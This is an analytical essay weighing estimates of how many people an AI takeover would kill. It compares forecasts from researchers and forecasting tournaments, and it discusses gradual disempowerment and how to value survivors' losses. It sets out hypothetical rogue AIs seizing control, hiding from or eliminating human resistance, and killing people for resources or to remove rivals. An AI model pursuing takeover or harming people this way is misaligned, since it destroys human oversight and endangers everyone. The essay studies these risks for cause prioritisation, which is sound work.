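An AI might also want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. Training data is full of material about humans, so an AI could develop odd preferences about what humans should be like. Greenblatt doubts that such preferences would last once the AI had thought about its goals, because it would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. He also considers whether one AI might threaten humans to extract something from another AI, which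 could lead to fates worse than death. Altogether, he gives deliberate killing an 8% chance of causing mass deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

The third cause is the takeover itself. If industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction, he guesses that the struggle for power kills 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. The fact that sparing people takes few resources helps much less here, because an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to save humans may not accept an extra 1% chance of losing.

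He thinks weaker AIs would kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning without killing. An AI that won only partial control might go on killing to keep it. The more rogue AIs there are, in different situations, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass deaths. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and it would lose their help by killing them.

Greenblatt would have given a higher figure if he hadn't been partly persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Readers objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule and other countries to trade with, while an AI would need neither. He answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many of their citizens either, yet their coups are often fairly bloodless. His better argument is that mass killing early in a takeover would provoke a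 much stronger response, at a stage when the AI could instead keep building up power. By the end, the AI would be so strong that killing people would barely improve its chances. This seems right for a patient AI that is well ahead of everyone, but less convincing for one that has rivals or expects its developer to replace it next year.

### Combining the causes

Adding the three chances of extinction gives 15% + 4% + 5% = 24%, or about a quarter. In the remaining three quarters of takeovers, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die from all causes together. So the expected share of people killed is:

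**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51**

He doesn't show how he arrived at the 35%, but we can check the total by treating the causes as separate dangers that each person has to survive. The chance of dying is 30% from industrial expansion and 25% from the struggle. For deliberate killing, 6% is reasonable because half of the 8% is extinction and the rest kills many people but not all. The chance of surviving all three is then 0.70 × 0.94 × 0.75 = 0.49, so 51% die. Adding the three percentages would give 61%, which counts some people as dying twice.

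The result depends heavily on the guess that there is an 85% chance of a small motive. If that chance falls to 50% and the other guesses stay the same, the expected death share rises to about 68%. One reader of the post agreed with the general argument but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 12.5%, the middle of that range, gives a death share of about 86%. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because an AI that doesn't care at all is likely to leave nobody alive.

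Greenblatt's view has changed too. In a 2023 discussion he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and said it would kill everyone in two thirds of those cases. When somebody asked why the figure was so high, he said he felt closer to a third that day, and he later edited it down to 20%. After the 2025 post he became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to 35%, and the chance of something like extinction to 25%. If that last figure also refers to industrial expansion, the same arithmetic gives an expected death share of about 57%, with extinction in about a third of takeovers. Nobody had observed anything relevant in the meantime, so changes this large suggest that the estimates are not firm.

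### The case that everyone dies

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), he addresses the hope that an AI would leave humans alone because it had no particular reason to harm them.

He replies that living things contain energy, and that an indifferent AI would take it. The sun has far more, but the AI can use both, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. And if the AI encloses the sun to capture its output, the Earth freezes, so people die whether or not the AI has any use for their bodies.

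Soares also argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Getting rid of humans seems easier to him than monitoring them forever while they try to evade it. A commenter objected that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using a minute fraction of its resources. On the commenter's figures, this is a good objection once the AI is in complete control, but it is much weaker during the takeover, when the AI has no such guards to spare.

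Greenblatt also thinks an indifferent AI would kill everyone, but he and Soares disagree about whether an AI would be indifferent. In Soares's view, making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making it safe. If developers could do that, there would probably be no takeover. He gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars arrived. The rest remain because some people like horses.

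Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Soares's post. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the probability nearer 50% than 99%. He estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and complained that Soares hadn't addressed how small that is. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano saw no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all. He thought the chance that it would care could be as low as 50%, but not 10%. He thought the most likely reason for humanity to die was conflict among AIs, while Soares expected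 one AI to win too quickly for long fights over resources.

In a separate set of guesses from 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies a one-in-two chance that a takeover would kill most people. The 11% covers deaths within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. He said that his probability of most people dying was close to his estimate of the expected fraction killed, and he warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. The guesses are now three years old, and he has said that his day job had little to do with the question of how many would die.

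Soares conceded in the discussion that he was not arguing with high confidence against humans getting some small future, perhaps in an alien zoo, and that he found it plausible that an AI would store human minds and sell them to aliens. But he objected that people who ask why an AI would kill them are not usually thinking of that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make such an AI's aims match human interests, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. The book also addresses whether humans would still be useful as trading partners and why an AI would not just leave them alone in such a big universe, according to its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 5*.

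Soares also replied to Greenblatt directly, in remarks that a reader copied into the discussion of Redwood Research's post. If an AI had weak preferences about humans, he expects those preferences would be distorted, and existing people would probably not be what best satisfied them. Where a person who wants company can buy a dog, an AI with a faint liking for humans could design something it liked better. Other readers made the same point about trade. A buyer might want humans frozen, or run on a computer as a curiosity, and stored copies take fewer resources to keep and appeal to more kinds of buyer than living people do. Greenblatt thinks living people would take only slightly more resources, and that any buyer trying to save humans would probably care about what those humans want.

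Another reader objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches rather than filling one per cent of the pantry with apples. Similarly, one billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that likes humans a little may like what it can do with a galaxy much more. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, where the AI is willing to give up a small *fraction* of what it has, however much that turns out to be. People do behave like this, and he says even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

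This exchange shows the disagreement most clearly, and it makes the 85% look too high. Greenblatt has shown that minds with the right kind of caring exist, but the only examples are human. It may help that today's AIs learn so much from human writing. But he later put the chance that AIs care enough on their own account at about 35%, so most of the rest of the 85% has to come from trade.

### Whether the toll would be close to zero or close to everyone

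In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a much higher estimate, that an AI takeover would kill 89% of people in expectation. He expects that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would, and he objects more to the idea of a toll in between than to the average.

He argues that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, and that either they would stop the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die and billions to survive, the AI would have to care enough about humans to choose a less lethal way of disarming them, but not enough to mind killing half of them by accident. He also argues that societies hold up under attack until their defences fail, and that deaths then rise suddenly, as they do in a pandemic when the hospitals are full. He also compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about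 half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half the passengers.

The forum user Linch, commenting on Hutchinson's post, also thought death tolls below 5% or above 95% were more plausible than anything like 35%, even in a violent takeover. A reader of *Quick polls on AGI doom* argued that the outcomes in between are unstable, because people who are powerless, useless and in the way end up dead.

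The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone on an aircraft hits the ground at the same moment and at about the same speed, whereas eight billion people live in very different places and depend on different supplies. Pandemics and genocides have almost always left survivors, even after defences failed. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of people. Levin's argument about resistance is better, because resistance would give the AI a reason to kill the survivors. But the argument applies mainly while people can still hurt the AI, since their anger gives it no reason to kill them once they can't.

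Another of Levin's arguments would raise the toll whether or not the middle is empty. He says that when present-day AIs defy people, they are usually lapsing into a confused or malicious persona rather than calculating. A future AI that misbehaved in the same way might kill everyone even if doing so did it great harm and keeping people alive would take few resources.

The 89% is harder to compare with Greenblatt's 50% than it seems. Levin gives three probabilities for how things turn out overall:

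- 29% that AI kills everyone, or leaves a tiny number alive in something like a zoo;
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99% of people;
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%.

He doesn't show how he gets from these figures to 89%, but the calculation seems to be (29 + 4) / 37, which assumes that outcomes in the 8% group kill half of humanity on average and leaves out the 63%. Leaving out the 63% is correct if every takeover kills more than 1% of people, because humans then keep control in all of those futures. If some of them are takeovers that kill almost no one, they belong in the denominator. The expected share of people killed falls to 70% if such takeovers make up 10 of the 63 percentage points, and to 50%, the same as Greenblatt's, if they make up 29. So much of the apparent gap could come from how often Levin and Greenblatt each expect an AI to take power without killing many people, and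 Levin doesn't give a figure for that.

MacAskill thinks such outcomes are common. In the same discussion under Hutchinson's post, he estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that humanity survives past 2100 is more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He also expects people to feel fairly content in most of these scenarios. But humanity would count as surviving even if only a few thousand people were left, so his estimate is compatible with almost any number of deaths.

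### Why only the average matters

Whether the death toll is all-or-nothing does not in itself change the donor's calculation. Suppose that every takeover kills exactly half of humanity, or that half of all takeovers kill everyone and the other half kill nobody. If survivors lose nothing else, m is 0.5 in both cases, so a programme that prevents one takeover in a thousand saves the same expected number of lives.

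This follows from the formula for m. With the survivor loss d set to zero, each outcome's loss is its death share f, and so m is just the average of f. If d is above zero but the same in every outcome, then:

**m = d + (1 − d) × (average of f)**

The spread of f still doesn't affect m. If d is 0.2 and the average death share is 0.5, m is 0.6 for both distributions above.

The spread does matter if survivors fare worse after a bloodier takeover. Say that d is 0.2 when nobody dies but 0.6 when half of humanity does. Then the all-or-nothing case has an m of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the case where every takeover kills half has an m of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The all-or-nothing case has the lower loss because nobody has to live through the aftermath of four billion deaths. The average is also not enough if safety work prevents some kinds of takeover more than others.

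It also means that Greenblatt could accept Linch's objection that hardly any single takeover would kill a third of humanity, without changing his total. His 35% is an average over every takeover that leaves survivors, and he says the struggle alone could kill most people or almost no one.

### When the death toll should change a decision

Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about this should rarely change what people do, even if someone moves from expecting 25% of people to die in a takeover to expecting 90%. Levin agrees, though he disagrees with Greenblatt about nearly everything else here. Christiano also agreed in 2023, when he found the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%.

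They are right about whether takeovers are worth trying to prevent. They are also right for longtermists, who think most of the loss comes from losing control of the future and would therefore value preventing a takeover almost as highly even if nobody died in it.

The choice between 25% and 90% can matter to a donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets, because the higher figure makes each dollar of AI safety spending 3.6 times as effective at preventing deaths. If nets cost $5,500 per life saved, and counting only deaths, it changes which option is cheaper when AI safety's cost per life under the all-extinction assumption is between about $1,400 and $5,000. Hazem's estimate of $1,800 is in that range. The 2022 forum estimate of $375 and Lewis's $98,000 are well outside it, so Greenblatt's remark also holds here for someone who believes either of those.

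The death toll also matters when choosing between AI safety and work on another danger, such as pandemics, whose toll doesn't depend on what AIs want. It also affects what people should tell the public. In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. The commenter said that telling them death is nearly certain, if it is closer to an even chance, would frighten them into giving support on a false basis. Soares rejected the charge and said that the futures he expects include a step he would squarely call death.

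In the table, Christiano's death share and both of Levin's figures come from dividing their overall probabilities. The row for Greenblatt's later view uses the same arithmetic as before, with his revised figures for industrial expansion.

| Author | Share of takeovers that kill everyone | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | No figure | About 0.5 |
| Greenblatt, first figures, 2023 | 0.33 | At least 0.5 |
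| Redwood Research (Greenblatt), 2025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Greenblatt, later view | About 0.33 | About 0.57 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Nearly 1, no exact figure | Nearly 1, no exact figure |
| Levin, 2026 | At most 0.78 | 0.89, or less if some takeovers are bloodless |
| MacAskill, 2026 (any disempowerment, up to 2100) | Under 0.5, perhaps 0.2 or less | No figure |

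## What forecasts and surveys say about extinction and partial die-offs

A guess about how many people an AI takeover would kill is only useful alongside a guess about how likely a takeover is. Forecasters have also estimated more directly how likely AI is to kill a given share of humanity by a given date. A donor can multiply that probability by the number of deaths without first deciding which catastrophes are existential.

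The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had very good records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on existential risk in general or on a particular danger such as AI or pathogens. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. Nobody could check forecasts for 2050 or 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

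A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before that period ends. Extinction means that the population falls below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for catastrophes caused by AI:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% dead, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
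| Extinction, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| At least 10% dead, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so the probability of a catastrophe minus the probability of extinction is the chance of a partial die-off. By 2100, that is 1.75 percentage points for the superforecasters and 9 for the AI experts. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, because the forecaster with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

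In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that superforecasters and experts in a forecasting tournament differed by a factor of six to eight on how dangerous AI is, and that four months of discussion barely changed this. But the two groups roughly agreed on what share of AI catastrophes would be extinctions: 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. In an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists, respondents gave a 5% chance of superintelligent AI killing a billion people and a 5% chance of it causing extinction. Unlike the tournament forecasts, those answers fit the assumption that every AI catastrophe kills everyone.

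### Turning two probabilities into expected deaths

In a population of 8.3 billion, the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 equals 249 million expected deaths. Their 9% chance of a partial die-off is harder to convert, because the definition only sets a minimum of 10% dead. If every partial die-off killed exactly 10% of people, this risk would add 75 million expected deaths. If the average die-off killed half of humanity, it would add 374 million.

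| Expected deaths by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction | 31.5 million | 249 million |
| From partial die-offs, a tenth killed | 14.5 million | 75 million |
| From partial die-offs, half killed | 72.6 million | 374 million |
| Total | 46 to 104 million | 324 to 623 million |
| Share from partial die-offs | 32% to 70% | 23% to 60% |

A calculation that counts only extinctions would miss between a quarter and two thirds of these deaths. But all the totals are below the 830 million that comes from multiplying Ord's 10% by the number of people alive.

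Many people alive today will also die of ordinary causes long before 2100, so the forecasts for 2050 may suit this donor better. The experts' 2050 forecasts imply 124 to 253 million expected deaths under the same two assumptions.

A partial die-off could kill more than half of humanity. One of the main arguments against extinction in the tournament was that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. If eight million people survived for this reason, 99.9% of humanity would be dead, but this would not count as extinction in the tournament.

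The same caution applies to a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which concludes that killing every human would be very hard for an AI but doesn't rule it out. Its lead author presents the work to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* That finding is some reason to lower the probability of extinction, but a much weaker reason to lower the expected number of deaths, because an AI that killed 95% of people would still have killed 7.9 billion. If every partial die-off killed 95% of people, the experts' total would be about 960 million.

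### Forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called LEAP. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

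Even in the rapid case, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower probability than the 12% the 2022 experts gave without any condition. The panels contain different people, so this probably isn't a trend. Williams notes that the tournament recruited some of its experts from the study of existential risk, and people who choose that field tend to be worried already.

The highlights from the 2026 survey don't include a probability of extinction. If a quarter of the catastrophes were extinctions, as in the 2022 experts' answers, the expected deaths would be 54 to 104 million with slow AI progress and 270 to 519 million with rapid progress. Expected deaths are five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, while raising the average partial die-off from a tenth of humanity to half nearly doubles them.

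The tournament's short-range questions answered so far don't show which group to trust, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did.

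AI has progressed faster than the tournament's participants expected, which is a reason to raise their 2022 figures. A survey taken after the tournament suggests by how much. It asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that condition, and the experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Part of this increase could come from the wording, because the conditional question didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

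Metaculus has a long-running set of questions that separates the chance of an AI catastrophe from its size. Multiplying the forecasts for two of them gives the chance that an AI failure kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. In May 2023, forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world population would fall by at least a tenth from any cause, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if it did, which makes 17%. By late 2024, the forecasts in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* were 30% and 37%, which makes 11%.

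Metaculus forecasters have also estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will reduce the population by 95% or more. Their forecast was 68% in May 2023 and 45% in December 2024, when the page for Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) displayed a range of 13% to 86%. By August 2025 it was 22%. If all other AI catastrophes kill at least 10% of people, the 2023 forecast implies that the average catastrophe kills at least 68% of humanity, and the 2025 forecast implies at least 29%.

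On the same site, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is roughly the same as the tournament's extinction question. In October 2025, the forecast from 76 people was 2%, between those of the tournament's two groups.

It's hard to see what forecasters could have learned in two years to justify cutting the 95% figure by two thirds. A July 2025 forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk look reliable, partly because there is little good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. The donor should probably treat all these numbers as systematically collected opinions. Using them is still better than assuming that everybody dies, because the people who gave them had to consider smaller death tolls separately.

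### When one question covers both death and disempowerment

Many surveys include no question about smaller death tolls. AI Impacts, for example, asks AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Like a probability of existential catastrophe, their answers can't be converted into a death toll.

Two researchers who both answer 10% when surveyed about existential risk from AI may expect very different numbers of deaths. If one thinks AI will either kill everyone or do no lasting harm, that answer implies 830 million expected deaths. If the other puts extinction at 1% and assigns the remaining 9% to a world where AI systems run everything and nobody dies, it implies 83 million. A third researcher could answer 10% and expect no deaths at all. Surveying more people doesn't help, because the survey doesn't collect the information that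 distinguishes these views. Like any estimate of existential risk, the answers also leave out deaths in disasters from which humanity recovers.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median probability for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years (extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being), the medians were 40% and 30%.

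The disagreement shrank from a factor of more than 160 to a factor of 1.3. But the second question changed both the outcomes and the time limit, so we can't tell from the answers how much each change contributed. The time limit probably explains much of the drop, because the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group. A disaster in 2450 would kill nobody who is alive today. The sceptics' 30% sounds far more alarming than their 0.12%, but it is nearly useless for a donor who counts only present lives.

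The word "catastrophe" is similarly ambiguous. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a late-2025 study in which experts rated AI risks anonymously over three rounds, and mentions that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That chance amounts to five expected deaths if a catastrophe kills 50 people, and 83 million if it kills a tenth of humanity. The 2026 LEAP survey used both thresholds. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, but only a 1% to 5% chance of a death toll above a tenth of humanity by then, depending on how fast AI advances.

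Even careful survey designers can make mistakes in reporting forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it had reported one question. That question had asked people to predict a later judgement by the panel, not simply to give their own probability of an event.

### Whether smaller catastrophes raise the value tenfold

In a 2018 reply to Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a reader argued that Lewis had understated the case, because most work that prevents extinction also prevents lesser catastrophes, which are much more likely. The reader thought that counting these might make the work ten times as valuable, and gave the example that defences against an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone would also help against one that could kill 100 million people.

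The tournament's figures make it possible to check. Suppose the work cuts extinctions and partial die-offs in the same proportion, and survivors lose nothing. Counting the die-offs then multiplies the lives saved by:

**1 + (probability of a partial die-off × average death share) / probability of extinction**

The table gives this multiplier for partial die-offs that kill, on average, a tenth or half of all people. The last column is the ceiling, which assumes that they kill practically everyone. "Best-scoring" superforecasters are the 16 who best predicted other participants' answers.

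| Risk by 2100 and who forecast it | Extinction | At least 10% dead | A tenth killed | Half killed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI experts | 3% | 12% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| AI, best-scoring superforecasters | 0.088% | 1.82% | 3.0 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 1% | 3% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.8% | 8.9 | 41 | 80 |
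| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.074% | 4% | 6.3 | 28 | 54 |
| All causes, superforecasters | 1% | 9.05% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 9 |

For AI, neither full group's figures can produce a factor of ten, whatever share of people the partial die-offs kill. Adding disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity can't realistically make up the difference. The AI experts would have to expect nearly two of these smaller disasters this century, each killing just under 10% of people, even if the partial die-offs killed almost everyone.

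The best-scoring superforecasters do reach that multiplier if the average die-off kills half of humanity. Their multiplier is high because they think extinction is so unlikely. They expect fewer AI deaths in total than the superforecasters as a whole, so their high multiplier doesn't make AI safety a better buy.

The argument works much better for the reader's example of engineered pathogens. Partial die-offs from these pathogens raise the value about ninefold on the superforecasters' figures, even if each kills only a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters also gave a 4% chance that such a pathogen kills more than 1% of people, and counting those smaller pandemics raises the factor to at least 12. The biorisk experts disagree, because they think extinction is a hundred times more likely than the superforecasters do. Only seven of these experts answered the final survey, so their median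 could easily have been different.

Lewis's 1% risk of extinction from all causes happens to match the superforecasters' figure. Counting partial die-offs would lower the cost per life from $98,000 to about $54,000 if they kill a tenth of humanity on average, or to about $20,000 if they kill half. Even a tenfold reduction, to $9,800, would leave it above the $5,500 for nets.

These multipliers apply only to estimates that start from extinction. Estimates that start from existential risk already include unrecoverable die-offs, so only recoverable ones need to be added. The 2023 contest entry *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to separate unrecoverable catastrophes from recoverable ones. It divides the Metaculus figure of 17% for an AI catastrophe by a 65% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, which gives a 26% chance of catastrophe if such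 AI arrives. It then splits the 26% into 11.7% unrecoverable and 14.3% recoverable, using guesses about competition, speed and alignment.

If every unrecoverable catastrophe killed everyone, including recoverable ones would raise expected deaths by 12% if those kill a tenth of humanity, or by 61% if they kill half. If unrecoverable catastrophes killed only half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt expects of takeovers, expected deaths from both kinds together would be between 62% and 111% of the deaths expected from unrecoverable catastrophes alone if those killed everyone. On these guesses, deaths from recoverable catastrophes could fully offset the reduction in expected deaths that comes from accounting for takeovers that leave survivors.

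But AI safety spending might not prevent those deaths. About three quarters of the recoverable risk in this model comes from AI that people still control, for example when it makes a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. Research on keeping AI systems from seizing power would do little to reduce that risk. In the part of the model where humans lose control of an AI, the probabilities are 5.7% for an unrecoverable catastrophe and 3.3% for a recoverable one. The same two death shares give a total between 56% and 79% of the all-extinction figure.

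## How to count people who survive but lose control

The estimates so far count only deaths, which sets the survivor loss, d, to zero. Preventing an AI regime that ruled everyone forever but killed nobody would then be worth nothing to the donor. People who support AI safety may object that permanent subjection is bad for those who live through it. Critics may object that survivors would gain if machines ran the economy well and everyone became rich, in which case setting d to zero would overstate the value of preventing a takeover.

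Christiano (2023) writes in *My views on “doom”* that an AI takeover might not lead to a terrible future, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average. He seems to mean the future as a whole, so his average can't simply serve as the value of d for people alive today.

### What losing control could be like

If a violent takeover killed half of humanity, nearly everyone left would be grieving for relatives and friends, as well as having lost power. They might also live in shelters on a ruined planet, because, as Redwood Research notes, an AI that only slightly wanted to keep people alive might still destroy the biosphere. A low d is hard to defend for these people, at least in the early years.

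Humanity could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because they need human labour to function. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the same work for less, firms that keep human staff lose out to firms that don't, and wages dwindle. A government funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to care what its citizens want, and the companies that earn those profits can use them to influence policy. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

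The process could leave people in very different conditions. In what Kulveit's group calls relative disempowerment, people lose only their influence, and they keep their wealth or grow richer through investments or state payments. Their quality of life need not fall below today's, so d could be close to zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, and d could be close to 1. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while people still had useful work to do, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

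Slow decline also does less harm to people alive today, because many of them would die of other causes before the worst of it. Someone with 32 years left might live normally for 20 of them and then find each remaining year half as good. They would lose the equivalent of 6 years out of 32, so d would be about 0.19, compared with 0.5 if the hardship began at once.

The rulers could also be human. Dictators today need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which limits how badly they can treat everyone else. A small group whose AI systems replaced all of these people would not face that limit. It might share its enormous wealth out of mild generosity, or it might enjoy having people at its mercy, so the range of possible d is especially wide here. Redwood Research's definition of a takeover excludes AIs that a group of humans controls, so Greenblatt's death share of about 51% doesn't estimate how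 many people such a group would kill.

### The case for counting only deaths

The best argument for setting d to zero is that the benchmark also counts only deaths, since the $5,500 for malaria nets is a cost per death averted. A donor who adds survivors' losses to the AI side should also count the non-fatal harm that global health programmes prevent, or the comparison will favour AI safety.

It's also doubtful that one person loses much when humanity loses control of its future, since hardly anybody has a noticeable influence on that future now. Someone who keeps their home, health and family under AI rule but loses one vote among millions may not find life much worse. MacAskill expects people to feel fairly content in most such scenarios, so he would presumably put d near zero.

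But control also protects people from what their rulers might do next, and a population that has permanently lost it can't remove bad rulers. A donor can account for this without valuing self-rule in itself, by estimating the chance of poverty, fear or mistreatment and including those harms in d. Even then, d would be zero only if the harms happened to equal the gains.

### Borrowing from health economics

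Health economists face a similar problem when they compare a treatment that saves lives with one that relieves pain. One solution is the disability weight, which rates how bad a health condition is from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (equivalent to death) (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014, *Review of disability weight studies*). Five years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as one healthy year lost. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, based on a survey of 37,318 people, the weights range from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck.

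Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) use a scale that runs the other way, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 are 7 QALYs. For a survivor who would otherwise have been in full health, d is 1 minus the QALY weight of life under AI rule. A survivor whose life would otherwise have had a weight of 0.8 would lose 0.8 QALYs a year by dying, so a drop of 0.08 in that weight is a d of 0.1.

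Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to measure ill health, get disability weights by surveying the public. They give people short descriptions of two health states and ask which is healthier. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes these surveys, which took place in nine countries and online. The answers only put conditions in order, so to place them between perfect health and death, the researchers also ask people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease. If preventing 5,000 cases of a condition seems as good as saving 1,000 lives, the condition's weight is 0.2.

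QALY weights often come from a method called time trade-off. A person imagines living for ten years in some state of ill health and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is eight, the weight is 0.8.

The published weights don't transfer to political control. A sensible respondent asked which of two people is *healthier* would see no difference between a healthy citizen and a healthy subject of an AI regime. Cooper's *Better data for better decisions* lists the five areas covered by EQ-5D, the most common QALY questionnaire: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A calm, fit person with no say in anything would get full marks, so a donor using EQ-5D would find a d of zero only because it has no question about freedom.

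A newer questionnaire does ask about control. For *Valuing the EQ Health and Wellbeing Short Using Time Trade-Off*, Mukuria, Peasgood and colleagues (2023) interviewed 520 people in the UK and combined their time trade-offs with choices between pairs of health states. Feeling most or all of the time that you have no control over your daily life lowers the value of a year by 0.082. Constant exhaustion lowers it by the same amount, constant loneliness by 0.120 and very severe pain by 0.372.

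Mukuria's group was puzzled by the low figure for control. In studies of social care, people rate having no control over daily life as the worst of the losses listed. *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* reports a similar inconsistency. Control ranked near the bottom in that survey but third to fifth in earlier ones. The ranking seems to depend heavily on what else is on the list.

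Control over daily life is also different from a say in humanity's future. A rich person in a one-party state may have plenty of control over their own life but no say in how the country is run. The 0.082 figure is therefore most relevant to survivors whose daily lives an AI manages closely, and these people would probably have other problems as well.

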